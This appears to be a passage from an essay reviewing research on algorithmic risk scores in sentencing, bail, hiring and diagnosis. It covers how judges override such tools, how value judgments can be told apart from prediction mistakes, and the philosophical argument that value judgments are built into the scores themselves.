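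The tool, as Stevenson and Doleac describe it, covers people with a drug, larceny or fraud conviction who have no record of violent crime and for whom the sentencing guidelines recommend jail or prison. The score adds up points for factors such as past convictions, gender, employment and marital status. Being under 30 adds 13 points, while five or more earlier terms of incarceration add only nine. The commission set a cut-off to identify the lowest-risk 25%, but by 2016, *Judging Risk* reports, 46% of eligible offenders scored as low risk. If an offender scores below the cut-off, a probation officer or prosecutor ticks a box on the worksheet that recommends an alternative punishment. The alternative is probation for someone who would otherwise go to jail, and probation or a shorter jail term for someone who would otherwise go to prison. Judges can ignore the recommendation, and one told researchers,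 in effect, that the score was no more credible than a psychic's prediction.

Offenders just below the cut-off are much like those just above it, but only those below get the recommendation, so comparing the two groups' sentences measures its effect. Stevenson and Doleac made this comparison after checking that age, race, past convictions and the guideline sentence did not change abruptly at the cut-off. Offenders just below it were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The recommendation influenced judges, but they diverted only 44% of the offenders who received it.

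The researchers estimated the effect of the whole policy by comparing eligible and ineligible offenders before and after its introduction. Incarceration did not fall overall. Judges diverted more offenders below the cut-off but fewer above it, apparently because they read a missing recommendation as advice against leniency. There was also no robust evidence that reoffending fell. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024), the published version of the study, also finds no detectable gain in public safety. It attributes this to judges systematically departing from the recommendations, which suggests that they had other objectives.

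The tool's weakness as a predictor may be part of the explanation. Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023) to the published article reports an AUC of 0.579 for the tool. This means that if we pair an offender who reoffends with one who doesn't, the tool ranks the two in the wrong order about 42% of the time. A machine-learning model with far more data on each offender reached only 0.591. The offenders are all rather similar, which makes them hard to rank. Even a judge who followed every recommendation might have prevented little crime.

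Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024) describes a more favourable study of over 50,000 Virginia convictions, led by Yi-Jen Ho. About 14% of offenders reoffended when judges accepted the tool's recommendation of an alternative punishment, compared with nearly 26% when judges jailed them against it. Ho concludes that following the tool reduces both jail and reoffending. The comparison doesn't establish this, because judges chose whom to jail and may have correctly picked the riskier people. Jail could also have made people more likely to reoffend. But Stevenson and Doleac used the cut-off to isolate the effect of incarceration and found that incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing, so the judges' selection is the likelier explanation.

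### Leniency towards young offenders

Youth raises the risk of reoffending but reduces culpability, the degree to which a person is to blame. Stevenson and Slobogin, in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, found that age alone explains almost 60% of the variation in the COMPAS score for violent reoffending, substantially more than criminal history does. According to the Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the “black box”* (2018), they also found that 18-year-old defendants score twice as high on average as 40-year-olds. The label "high risk" suggests bad character, so a judge who doesn't know how much of a teenager's score comes from her age may hold her youth against her when it should count in her favour.

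Virginia's judges largely avoided this. Stevenson and Doleac found that, among offenders with the same score and guideline sentence, judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert those under 23. In a similar comparison in the *Online Appendix*, young offenders' sentences were about 23% shorter than older offenders'. Women's sentences were about 12% shorter than men's, and unemployed offenders' were about 7% shorter than employed offenders'. Stevenson and Doleac suggest, only as an exploratory hypothesis, that sympathy for mothers and for people who steal or sell drugs out of poverty could explain these differences.

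The tool nevertheless raised young offenders' probability of incarceration by about 4 percentage points relative to that of older offenders. In the 2019 simulation of full compliance, the relative rise was 15 points. In the appendix to the 2024 article, the simulated rise ranges from about 8 to 16 points, depending on the definition of full compliance, and estimates of the actual rise remain between 4 and 5 points.

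These figures measure a gap between age groups, and that gap can widen even when both groups benefit. In one version of the simulation, no low-risk offender is incarcerated and all other offenders keep the sentences they really received, so nobody is sentenced more harshly. Incarceration falls by about 19 percentage points among eligible offenders, but the gap between young and old widens by 12 points because fewer young people have low scores. A judge who cares mainly about keeping young people out of jail should prefer this version to what happened, but one who objects to treating the young more harshly than older people who are equally or more to blame might not. Young people end up worse off than they really were only in the versions where those with high scores also lose the leniency that judges showed them individually.

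### The same discretion and race

Judges also used their discretion in a way that is much harder to defend. Stevenson and Doleac found that, among offenders in the highest risk category with similar scores and guideline sentences, judges were about three percentage points less likely to divert Black offenders than white ones. The 2019 paper found no significant difference among low scorers, but according to the AI Incident Database's later summary of the research, judges followed recommendations for leniency more often for white defendants. In the appendix, Black offenders' sentences are about an eighth longer than those of white offenders with the same risk score and guideline sentence.

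Ho, too, found that judges disproportionately denied low-risk Black offenders alternatives to incarceration. These offenders received jail terms averaging a month longer than those of similar white offenders. The economist Albright found that recommending leniency in Kentucky bail decisions widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical scores.

Unlike youth, race cannot reduce an offender's blame. If judges thought the Black offenders were riskier than their scores implied, they were making a forecast. If they simply felt less sympathy for them, they were making a value judgment that few would defend openly. A departure from the score is therefore not justified merely because it expresses a value.

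Forcing judges to follow the tool would not reliably have closed the racial gap either. Black offenders have higher scores on average, partly because the score includes past incarceration and employment. In the 2019 simulation, full compliance raised their incarceration by 3.7 points relative to white offenders. In the later versions, the change ranged from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 3.

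### Validity and diversity in hiring

In hiring, researchers can quantify the conflict between predicting well and treating groups equally. They measure a selection method's predictive validity by the correlation between applicants' scores and their later job performance. In 2007 the psychologists Wilfried De Corte, Filip Lievens and Paul Sackett published a way to find the best available trade-offs between validity and diversity. It tries different weightings of tests and interviews and keeps those whose validity can't be improved without reducing diversity, and vice versa.

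A made-up example shows the kind of choice that results. Suppose that a written test has a validity of 0.5 and an interview 0.4, and that the two are uncorrelated. Minority applicants average one standard deviation below majority applicants on the test, but only a fifth of a standard deviation below them on the interview. If the scores follow a bell curve and the employer always passes 20% of majority applicants, the options include these:

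| Weight of test to interview | Validity | Minority applicants who pass |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 4 (the most accurate) | 0.64 | 4% |
| 1 to 2 | 0.58 | 7% |
| Interview only | 0.40 | 15% |

Giving up 0.06 of validity raises the minority pass rate from 4% to 7%, and raising it to 15% means giving up another 0.18. The employer can tell from this calculation how much validity it would lose by increasing diversity, but not whether the increase is worth the loss.

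The Fortune 500 firm that Li and colleagues studied could have improved both accuracy and diversity before having to trade one for the other, because the exploring model did better than the firm's human recruiters on both. Compared with the conventional model, the exploring model was somewhat less accurate but would have brought many more Black and Hispanic applicants to interview. An employer who defends a lack of diversity as necessary for accuracy should first check that its current hiring method achieves that accuracy.

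### If the outcome were certain

Suppose a tool could predict with certainty whether a defendant would commit an offence if released. It would produce no false positives or false negatives, so it would no longer matter how many needless detentions a judge would accept to avoid one missed offence. The judges Monahan and Silver surveyed named very different risk thresholds for commitment, but they would all commit the same people if every risk were either 0 or 100%. Much of what people call value judgment in the use of risk scores is therefore about how to act under uncertainty, and it matters less as prediction improves.

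A judge who knew for certain what a person would do after release would still have to compare the harm of jail with the harm of the offence. The median answer in Stevenson and Mayson's survey implies that a judge should not jail a man for a month to prevent one burglary, even if he is certain to commit it. A cap on punishment would still apply. Some people would also insist that a responsible adult must stay free to decide against a crime until he starts to commit it. The judge would also still need to find out whether supervision or drug treatment could prevent the offence with less harm than jail.

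A still better tool could predict every result of every option, including the lost job and the effect of treatment. This would settle all the factual questions, including whether the drug would give the violinist a tremor. She would still have to decide whether keeping a steady hand matters more to her than avoiding the illness the drug prevents, and a court would still have to decide what an offender deserves.

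For an employer, perfect prediction might remove the conflict between validity and diversity. A perfect score would differ between groups only as much as their job performance did, and that difference could be much smaller than the one on a written test. If the groups performed equally well, the most accurate selection would also treat them equally, but otherwise the employer would still have to choose between validity and diversity.

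### "She is young and will mature"

Judges' reasons often combine culpability and risk, even though the two are easy to separate in a thought experiment. Suppose a judge in Virginia diverts a 20-year-old woman with a high score on the grounds that she is young and will mature. The judge could be making a forecast that conflicts with the tool's. The score predicts new convictions over three years, and it adds 13 points for people under 30 because they are more likely to get one. A judge who expects this woman to settle down sooner than others her age is probably wrong unless the judge knows something about her that the score doesn't account for.

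The judge may instead mean that the defendant will have stopped offending by the time she is 30. That does not contradict the score, which covers a shorter period. The Prison Policy Initiative notes that violent crime peaks at around age 21, which gives the judge's forecast some support, and the forecast matters a good deal when the alternative is a long sentence. The score leaves out this later outcome, but a tool with a longer horizon could predict it.

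The same words can also express a value judgment. Young people are more impulsive and give in more easily to pressure from friends, so the judge may think she deserves less blame for what she did. That reason would hold even if she were certain to steal again. Stevenson and Doleac think it unlikely that judges who divert young offenders are simply making prediction mistakes, because American law has a long tradition of leniency towards the young, including a separate justice system for minors in every state. But in describing that tradition, they mention both reduced culpability and the expectation that many young people will grow out of crime. The tradition makes a value judgment plausible, but it doesn't show which reason a particular judge acted on.

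One way to identify the judge's reason for leniency is to ask what would change her mind. Suppose she learned that 40% of 20-year-olds with this woman's record had a new felony conviction within three years, and that most of those were still offending at 35. She would withdraw the leniency if it rested on a forecast and keep it if it rested on culpability or mercy. Virginia's judges could not easily ask themselves this, because the worksheets gave them a rank but no reconviction rates. Given those rates, many would probably have chosen a sentence longer than they had first planned but still shorter than a 40-year-old would get, because they held both reasons.

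## Telling a value judgment from a prediction mistake

Researchers who study judges can rarely ask them what would change their minds, so they work from court records. These contain the judge's decision, some facts about the defendant and, if the judge released him, what he did next. Suppose a judge released a 20-year-old with an estimated 60% risk of missing court and detained a 45-year-old with an estimated 40% risk. If those estimates are right, she detained the defendant who was more likely to appear.

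She may have misjudged both risks, for instance by putting the younger man's at 30% and the older man's at 50%. Or she may have known the risks and thought jail worse for the young. Under the errors-only formula, anyone who releases a defendant at 60% risk must regard a needless detention as at least 1.5 times as bad as a missed court date, and anyone who detains a defendant at 40% must regard it as at most two-thirds as bad. She would therefore have to consider needlessly jailing the 20-year-old at least 2.25 times as bad as needlessly jailing the 45-year-old, which is not an outlandish view. She may also have had private information, for instance because an employer came to court to vouch for the younger man. The two decisions fit all three explanations equally well.

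Economists call this an identification problem, and collecting more decisions of the same kind does not solve it. Rambachan (2022) proves a general version of the problem in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*. If every recorded fact about a defendant may affect the payoffs, and the judge may have some useful private information, then researchers can always find payoffs that would justify her decisions. For example, if she jails everyone arrested on a Tuesday, they can assume that she minds jailing those people less.

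### Defendants who differ only in risk

To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need defendants who differ in risk but are alike in everything that could affect the payoffs. Suppose the same judge also detained a second 20-year-old, on the same charge as the first, whose risk was only 30% because he had never missed a hearing. Leniency towards the young cannot explain why she jailed him but released the first defendant, whose risk was 60%. This reasoning assumes that a record of missed hearings affects only the risk, and not how bad jail would be for the defendant or how much another missed hearing would matter. Economists call such an assumption an exclusion restriction, because it excludes a characteristic from the payoffs.

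Private information could still explain a single pair of decisions, but it cannot explain every pattern across many. Suppose that the judge releases people whose risk, given everything she knows, is below a threshold *t*, and detains those above it. Let *r* be the share of people in some released group who miss court, and *d* the share in some detained group who would have missed it. If the payoffs are the same for both groups and she judges the risks correctly, then

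*r* ≤ *t* ≤ *d*.

This holds whatever she learned in the courtroom, because she has already used that information to decide who is above the threshold. If 45% of a released group miss court and only 35% of a detained group would have missed it, no threshold fits her decisions. Rambachan calls this a misranking. By jailing more people from the first group and fewer from the second, she could have reduced missed hearings while jailing the same number of people.

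Rambachan also proves the converse for payoffs that consist of the costs of the two errors. If a judge's decisions contain no misranking, some combination of payoffs and private information would justify all of them. A judge who passes the test may therefore still predict badly in ways that can't be detected from the data.

### The outcomes that detention hides

Nobody can observe *d* directly, because a defendant in jail has no opportunity to miss court. This problem is called selective observation, because the decision that researchers want to evaluate also determines which outcomes they can see. Unless researchers put some limit on what the detained defendants might have done, a judge can always claim she knew that all of them would have missed court.

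When courts assign cases more or less at random, researchers can set an upper limit on the share of detained defendants who would have missed court. Suppose a strict judge releases 60 of every 100 defendants of a certain type, and 12 of the 60 miss court. A lenient judge releases 90 of every 100, and 18 of the 90 miss court. Because of the random assignment, both judges see the same mix of people. Even if all 10 people the lenient judge detained would have missed court, at most 28 of every 100 defendants of this type would miss court if released. The strict judge released 12 of those 28, so at most 16 of the 40 she detained, or 40%, would have missed court. If 45% of another group she released miss court, and the payoffs are the same for both groups, she has misranked the two groups' risk.

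The limit is tighter when some judges are very lenient, since they leave fewer outcomes unknown. The method doesn't require judges to agree about who is risky or to have equally good private information.

### An algorithm against all the judges at once

New York City is well suited to such studies because it assigns bail judges to shifts by rotation and asks them to consider only the risk that a defendant will fail to appear in court. In 2018 Kleinberg and colleagues used the city's records to estimate how much an algorithm could improve on its judges. Random assignment let them compare the algorithm with stricter judges. They started with defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose outcomes they knew, and had the algorithm jail the riskiest until it had jailed as many as the stricter judges did. In one simulation, crime fell by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or the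 jailing rate fell by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime.

Kleinberg and colleagues, who introduced the term omitted-payoff bias, checked whether the judges' other aims, where measurable, could explain these gains. Under the algorithm, every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and it could achieve this while reducing racial disparities. A judge who accepted more missed hearings to prevent violence, or more crime for the sake of racial equality, could therefore have served her own aims better by following the algorithm. The checks don't show whether the same is true of a judge who wanted to spare defendants with small children, or who thought jail especially harmful to the young.

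Rambachan instead objects that the comparison pools all the judges. Two judges might both predict perfectly, but one detains everybody above a 30% risk and the other everybody above 60%. The first jails a man at 40%, and the second releases a man at 50%. Neither judge has misranked anyone, but an algorithm that releases the first man and jails the second reduces missed hearings without jailing anyone extra. The gain comes from applying one threshold to everyone, not from better prediction. Reading the New York simulation as evidence of prediction mistakes requires assuming that payoffs are the same for all defendants and all judges, and that all the judges have equally good private information.

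The simulation therefore shows that New York could have had less crime or fewer people in jail. Kleinberg and colleagues also conclude that both strict and lenient judges misuse the information in a defendant's file, but that conclusion depends on those assumptions.

### Twenty-five judges, one at a time

Rambachan reanalyzed New York's records of arrests between November 2008 and November 2013. His main sample has 569,256 cases and 265 judges, and he tested the 25 judges who heard the most cases, at least 5,000 each. He tested each one separately, so that judges could differ in their payoffs and private information.

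The files are so detailed that even after he reduced every fact to a yes or no, there were 134,062 different combinations, with about four cases in each. To get groups large enough to compare, he trained a model on defendants whom other judges had released and used it to sort people into ten bands of predicted risk. He then checked whether the people each judge had released from the riskier half missed court more often than the people she had detained from the safer half possibly could have.

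The answer depends on which characteristics may affect the payoffs, so Rambachan ran the test under four assumptions. His percentages correspond to these numbers of judges:

| What may affect the payoffs | Judges who misranked, out of 25 | After correcting for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the defendant | 12 | 6 |
| Race | 12 | 6 |
| Race and age | 12 | 5 |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 14 | 8 |

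With 25 separate tests, a judge will sometimes fail by chance, so the correction keeps the probability of even one false alarm to 5%. Rambachan's headline finding, that at least 20% of New York's judges make systematic prediction mistakes, comes from the five judges in the third row. Strictly, that figure is a minimum for the 25 busiest judges, and the other 240 could be better or worse.

Stevenson and Doleac's research in Virginia suggests an obvious reply, namely that judges who go easy on the young will look worse at predicting than they are. Rambachan's third row already allows for this. A judge may have any view at all about how bad it is to jail people of 25 and under compared with older people, and the number of judges who fail falls only from six to five. (It rises to eight in the last row, though giving judges more leeway should never make them look worse. The likely reason is that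 the risk bands are different when the model sorts people by charge instead of age, which changes what the test can detect.)

The reply is stronger for payoffs that the test does not allow for. Suppose a judge detains a man accused of attempted murder who is almost certain to come to court, and releases a car thief who often misses hearings. The test counts a pattern of such decisions as misranking because both defendants face felony charges, but the judge may care more about violence than attendance. Rambachan repeated the test with a target outcome that included rearrest as well as missed hearings and got similar results. This addresses the problem only in part, because a rearrest for theft then counts as much as one for assault. The city asks judges to consider only the risk of failure to appear, and Rambachan suggests legal limits as one basis for deciding what to exclude from the payoffs.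 A judge who also weighs violence may therefore exceed her authority, but that alone does not make her decision a prediction mistake.

The pattern of the errors gives some evidence of their cause. Where the data allow a conclusion, the judges who failed the test acted as if the difference in risk between the safest and the riskiest defendants were smaller than it is. Rambachan illustrates this underreaction with a judge who believes that two groups have risks of 67% and 33% when their true risks are 80% and 20%. For every judge who failed, the largest misranking involved people in the two highest or two lowest bands of risk, and most of these cases concerned Black defendants.

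Values could explain this only if the judges thought jail was worse for the people most likely to miss court. That is possible if many of those people are ill or homeless. But a judge who pays too little attention to the file would likely treat extreme cases as closer to average than they are. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, also note that reasoning about probabilities is hard even for experienced judges. Prediction mistakes seem the more likely explanation for most of these judges, though the test cannot prove this for any one of them.

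Rambachan then asked what would happen if an algorithm replaced the judges who failed the test. He measured the result by a weighted sum of missed hearings and needless detentions, and made the most pessimistic assumption about the outcomes nobody could see. When the algorithm decided only the cases with the highest and lowest risk, the result was never worse than the judges' own decisions, whatever the weights, and was up to 20% better. When it decided every case, the result depended on the weights, and full automation brought no improvement or made things worse if a needless detention was between 0.3 and 0.8 times as bad as a missed hearing. In cases of intermediate risk, the judges apparently had useful private information, or gave the two errors weights close to those in the measure.

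Correcting a clear misranking therefore doesn't require agreement about the payoffs, provided that the exclusion restriction is right. Handing over the remaining decisions does.

### Radiologists who treat more and miss more

People can mistake a value judgment for a prediction error, and they can also mistake a difference in predictive skill for a difference in values. When one doctor treats twice as many patients as another, people tend to call the first more cautious. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2019) tested this explanation on radiologists who diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays.

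The researchers used 5.5 million X-rays from emergency departments run by the US Veterans Health Administration. Which radiologist reads an X-ray depends largely on who happens to be available. Selective observation works in the opposite direction from bail, because the outcome is hidden when the doctor acts. Once a patient has taken antibiotics, it is usually impossible to tell whether he had pneumonia. The researchers count a case as missed if the radiologist finds no pneumonia and the patient is diagnosed with it within the next ten days.

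A radiologist at the 10th percentile diagnosed pneumonia in 6.3% of patients, and one at the 90th percentile in 11.2%. Chan and colleagues found that patients whose radiologist diagnosed pneumonia more often were also more likely to go home with untreated pneumonia. The radiologists must therefore differ in skill, because if they differed only in caution, those who diagnosed more patients would miss fewer cases.

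Chan and colleagues then fitted a model that estimates skill and payoffs separately. The average radiologist regarded a missed case as about 8 times as bad as a needless diagnosis, with the ratio ranging from 6.8 at the 10th percentile to 9.4 at the 90th. In the errors-only formula, these ratios correspond to thresholds between about 13% and 10%, a much narrower range than the judges' 1% to 56% for psychiatric commitment. The radiologists differed far more in skill. The correlation between what a radiologist saw in the X-ray and the patient's true condition was 0.72 at the 10th percentile and 0.93 at the 90th. Differences in skill could explain 44% of the variation in decisions and 83% of the variation in missed cases.

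Low skill leads to more treatment because a missed case is much worse than a needless diagnosis. Suppose 12% of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, and two radiologists both consider a missed case 8 times as bad as a needless diagnosis, so both treat anyone whose risk is above about 11%. One reads X-rays perfectly and treats 120 people. The other learns nothing from them, so he sees a 12% risk in everyone and treats all 1,000. An observer who assumed equal skill would conclude that the second radiologist was extremely averse to missing a case. Better training would help, but ordering both to treat the same number of people would make matters worse, because the second radiologist would have to leave many people untreated without knowing which of them were ill.

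A difference in values probably doesn't explain why some radiologists missed more cases. They would have had to pass over more likely cases on purpose while treating less likely ones, and it is hard to think of a reason to do that. The basic finding also holds at the 44 of 104 sites where the researchers found no sign that some radiologists received sicker patients. The 8 to 1 ratio and the 44% are less certain, because they depend on the model's assumptions about how radiologists form and use their impressions.

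Chan and colleagues see hints of the same problem in bail. They note that in Kleinberg's data, the extra people whom lenient judges released added about as much crime as if the judges had picked them at random. Those judges may have released more people because they valued liberty more, but that does not explain why they chose the extra people no better than chance.

### Overrides that do worse than chance

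*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges heard in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges saw a tool's recommendations, which were to detain the roughly 16% of defendants with the highest score for a new arrest and to grant the rest some form of release. The judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of those to release.

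A judge may override the tool because she wants to release more people than its designers did. If that is her only reason, she will still release people in the tool's order of risk, but go further up the list. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the tool at her own release rate, so that her overall strictness or leniency would not count against her. If she released 85% of defendants, they estimated how many of the 85% the tool ranked safest would have missed court or been rearrested. To estimate outcomes for people in jail, they plotted each judge's results against her release rate and extended the line to the point where a judge would release everyone.

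They estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the tool and 10% did better. On average, overrides raised the rate of misconduct, meaning missed hearings and new arrests, by 2.4 percentage points. About 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, though this share is quite uncertain, with a standard error of 14 points. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second, so the differences between judges were not just luck.

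The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released missed court or were arrested. Based on the extended line, that rate would have been 14.7% if the judges had released everyone. This implies that only about 9% of the people they jailed would have missed court or been arrested, although the estimate is too imprecise to rely on. Angelova and colleagues remark that releasing all defendants would lower the misconduct rate. The rate would fall among released people, but the number of defendants who miss court or get arrested would rise from about 13 to about 15 in every 100. Whether that increase is worth having 17 fewer people in jail per 100 defendants is a value judgment.

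Measuring overrides by misconduct alone gives a judge no credit for a value judgment about a particular defendant. If she releases a mother with a 25% risk of misconduct and detains a single man with a 15% risk, she does worse than the tool even if she knows both figures exactly. Angelova and colleagues answer that the law in this city requires judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. But they concede that a judge who pursued aims the law forbids would fail to follow her legal mandate, yet might still predict risk well.

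They also tested several such aims. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, to allow for judges who cared more about serious crime than about missed hearings, 91% of judges still did worse than the tool. The accurate judges also tended to be the racially fairer ones, which suggests that judges were not giving up accuracy for fairness. The researchers then repeated the comparison within groups of the same race, age, education or seriousness of charge. In every group, at least 74% of judges did worse than the tool, so leniency towards young defendants as a group cannot account for the result.

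Family duties, illness and job loss remain possible explanations, and they could easily make a good forecaster seem worse than the tool. It is harder to see how they could make a judge seem worse than chance. A judge who gave some weight to risk and some to motherhood would still beat a random draw, unless the people she favoured were also much riskier than average. The finding that most judges do worse than the tool on their legal task still holds despite the reply. It does not follow that all 90% are poor forecasters, but many of them probably are.

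Private information, which the tool did not have, improved the better judges' decisions and made the other judges' decisions worse. The better judges did not override the tool less often or use its information differently. The researchers built a model of each group that imitated its decisions using only the information in the tool, and the two models did about equally well. The better judges outperformed their model, while the other judges did worse than theirs.

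In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges said they gave far more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, neither of which predicted misconduct particularly well. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges, but experience, political party and legal training made no clear difference.

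Two features of the comparison weaken these clues. The "high-skill" group includes every judge whose estimated chance of doing worse than the tool was below 90%, so it is broader than the 10% who beat the tool. Judges in this group also ordered supervision and drug and alcohol conditions more often. If those measures work, some of their success came from changing what defendants did after release rather than predicting it.

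The clearest sign of error is how judges behaved after hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a homicide or another very serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Usually a different judge had released that defendant, and he had no connection to the defendants who came next. Over the following four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate fell by about 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate showed no detectable change. The weaker judges may have overestimated the later defendants' risk or become more afraid of making a mistake. Neither reaction is based on any fact about the later defendants, so it is hard to defend as a value judgment about them.

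The judges in this city had little chance to learn anything useful. They generally decided before the hearing, from a written report, and the hearing lasted under five minutes, with the defendant on a video link. Private information might help judges more in a court where they have time to question people.

### Where several aims are legitimate

Outside bail, studies also tend to find that overrides lead to worse outcomes. Angelova and colleagues cite research by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which managers who often overrode a hiring test ended up with worse hires. They also cite a study by Abaluck and colleagues of blood thinners for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, which found that differences in how much the drugs would help patients could not justify most of the doctors' departures from the guideline. But that finding concerns medical benefit, and a patient who dreads bleeding,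 a side effect of the drugs, may have good reason to refuse one that would help him.

A study by Finkelstein and colleagues supports the idea that some departures are sensible. It found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less closely than other patients do. They know more than most people about the drugs, and they bear the consequences themselves. Angelova and colleagues suggest that expertise may explain this, though the doctors might equally be acting on how they weigh the side effects.

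The law lets judges pursue several aims in sentencing, and the risk score covers only some of them. Parole boards, too, may consider both what a prisoner deserves and the danger he poses. Angelova and colleagues consider this a serious obstacle to using their method at later stages of a criminal case, and they mention college admissions as a similar problem. The reply Stevenson and Doleac's work suggests is therefore strongest in sentencing, where a judge who does worse than the tool at preventing crime may have been pursuing another aim that the law permits.

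Rambachan's test could in principle work in sentencing, because it allows payoffs to vary with any characteristic the researcher chooses. But the researcher would also need a fact that predicts new crimes and that no judge could reasonably count for or against the offender in any other way, and the usual case file may not contain one. At a bail hearing, it is fairly plausible that a record of missed hearings matters only because it predicts more of them. At sentencing, earlier convictions raise the risk of reoffending, but many judges also think they make an offender more blameworthy. Youth also affects both risk and blame. Having a job lowers the risk, but it also means the offender would lose more by going to prison.

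## Value judgments already made inside the score

People who want the tool to predict and the judge to supply the values usually assume that the score itself contains no values. Philosophers of science have an argument against this, the argument from inductive risk. The term is Carl Hempel's, and it means the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. The best-known version comes from Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*:

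1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's work.
2. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad, morally, a mistake would be.
5. Scientists therefore make value judgments as part of their work.

A factory should require much more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. The evidence required in a statistical test should also depend on how serious a mistake would be. A researcher who tests at the 5% level accepts a one in twenty chance of a false alarm when there is nothing to find, and no theory determines that figure. The same reasoning applies when people set a decision threshold by weighing the harm from each kind of error, except that here it concerns what to believe.

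Rudner argued that scientists must make value judgments because nobody can test a hypothesis without deciding how much evidence is enough. He thought the usual arguments for values in science were too weak. They point out that scientists have prejudices and choose their topics according to their values. One can reply that prejudice is a failing and that the choice of topic comes before the science, but neither reply works against Rudner's argument.

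### Reporting a probability instead

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) rejected the first premise, arguing that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses and leave it to others to act on them. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor wants to give it to children, and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. Suppose the batch is 99.9% likely to be safe, and the doctor requires 99.99% but the vet only 99%. If the scientist declares the batch safe, the doctor may use a vaccine she should refuse. If the scientist applies the doctor's standard and declares it unsafe, the vet throws away a vaccine he could have used. If the scientist instead reports the probability, the doctor can refuse the batch and the vet can use it.

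Courts face the same problem when they use one tool for several decisions. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing. According to Partnership on AI's *Requirement 3*, the court also required a warning that the tool's intended use was for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole. The same probability can inform both treatment and sentencing decisions, but a cut-off suitable for offering someone drug treatment could be far too low for sending him to prison.

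Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that reporting a probability of 99.9% means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 99.9%, which again requires deciding that the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey answered that a scientist need not accept that hypothesis either, though he considered the objection one of the strongest against his view. His answer is plausible for personal confidence, since a skater can be 80% sure that the ice will hold without accepting any hypothesis about her own confidence.

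It is less convincing for risk tools. Printing a score of 20% amounts to claiming that the score is calibrated, which can be false, so somebody has to decide whether the model is accurate enough to give to a court. The developer could add a margin of error, such as 15% to 25%, but would then have to choose how often the margin may miss the true rate, the kind of choice Rudner started from. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers, partly by distinguishing private from public decisions. A developer may privately be unsure about a rate, but a court form usually has room for only one number.

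### Choices that come before the number

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, makes a broader objection to Jeffrey. Scientists can make mistakes when they choose a method, classify the evidence or interpret it. By the time they report a result, they have already settled many doubtful points. The people who use the result aren't told about the risks involved, so they can't weigh them.

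Her main example is research on whether dioxin, a toxic pollutant, causes cancer. In a study published in 1978, Dow Chemical toxicologists gave rats different doses for two years, and pathologists then examined slides of the females' livers. Regulators relied heavily on the results. Other pathologists re-examined the same slides in 1980 and 1990 and counted a different number of tumours each time. In the 1990 review, which the paper industry had requested, seven experts could not agree on how to classify the growths, so they settled it by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules as a result of the review.

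A pathologist who classes every borderline growth as harmless risks exposing the public to a poison, while one who classes them all as cancerous risks burdening industry with needless rules. If the pathologists don't know which rats got which dose, such errors often even out between the groups. But here the higher doses had visibly damaged the livers, so the pathologists could tell which rats had received them. Douglas claims that when the evidence leaves a case open, a scientist should consider the consequences of a mistake, though she doesn't think he may call a growth harmless because he wants it to be.

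Jeffrey's defenders could ask the pathologists for a probability for each slide and use those probabilities to calculate the final estimate. That might work for slides, but any study involves too many small choices to treat them all this way. Developers of a violence score face similar borderline cases when they decide whether an arrest for making threats counts as violent. A broad definition raises the predicted risk for everyone, and a judge who sees only the score may not know which definition the developers used.

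Biddle (2020), in *On Predicting Recidivism*, applies the argument to tools that predict reoffending. He argues that machine-learning systems contain values much as human decisions do, because their designers have to make trade-offs, some of which affect certain groups more than others.

Pruss (2021) argues in *Mechanical Jurisprudence and Domain Distortion* that risk tools also change how people reason about punishment. COMPAS uses facts such as education and family relationships, which may predict rearrest but don't make anyone more blameworthy. The commission that wrote the federal sentencing guidelines in the 1980s excluded characteristics such as age and race because they have little moral significance, even where they predict reoffending. Giving a sentencing judge a score built on such facts therefore favours crime prevention over desert, however accurate the score is. Pruss acknowledges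 that judges considered the risk of reoffending long before these tools, so it is unclear how much the tools have changed. She also claims that the tools presuppose a mechanical view of law, in which every case has one correct answer. That seems doubtful where judges can ignore the score, as Virginia's judges often did.

### The immigration detention tool

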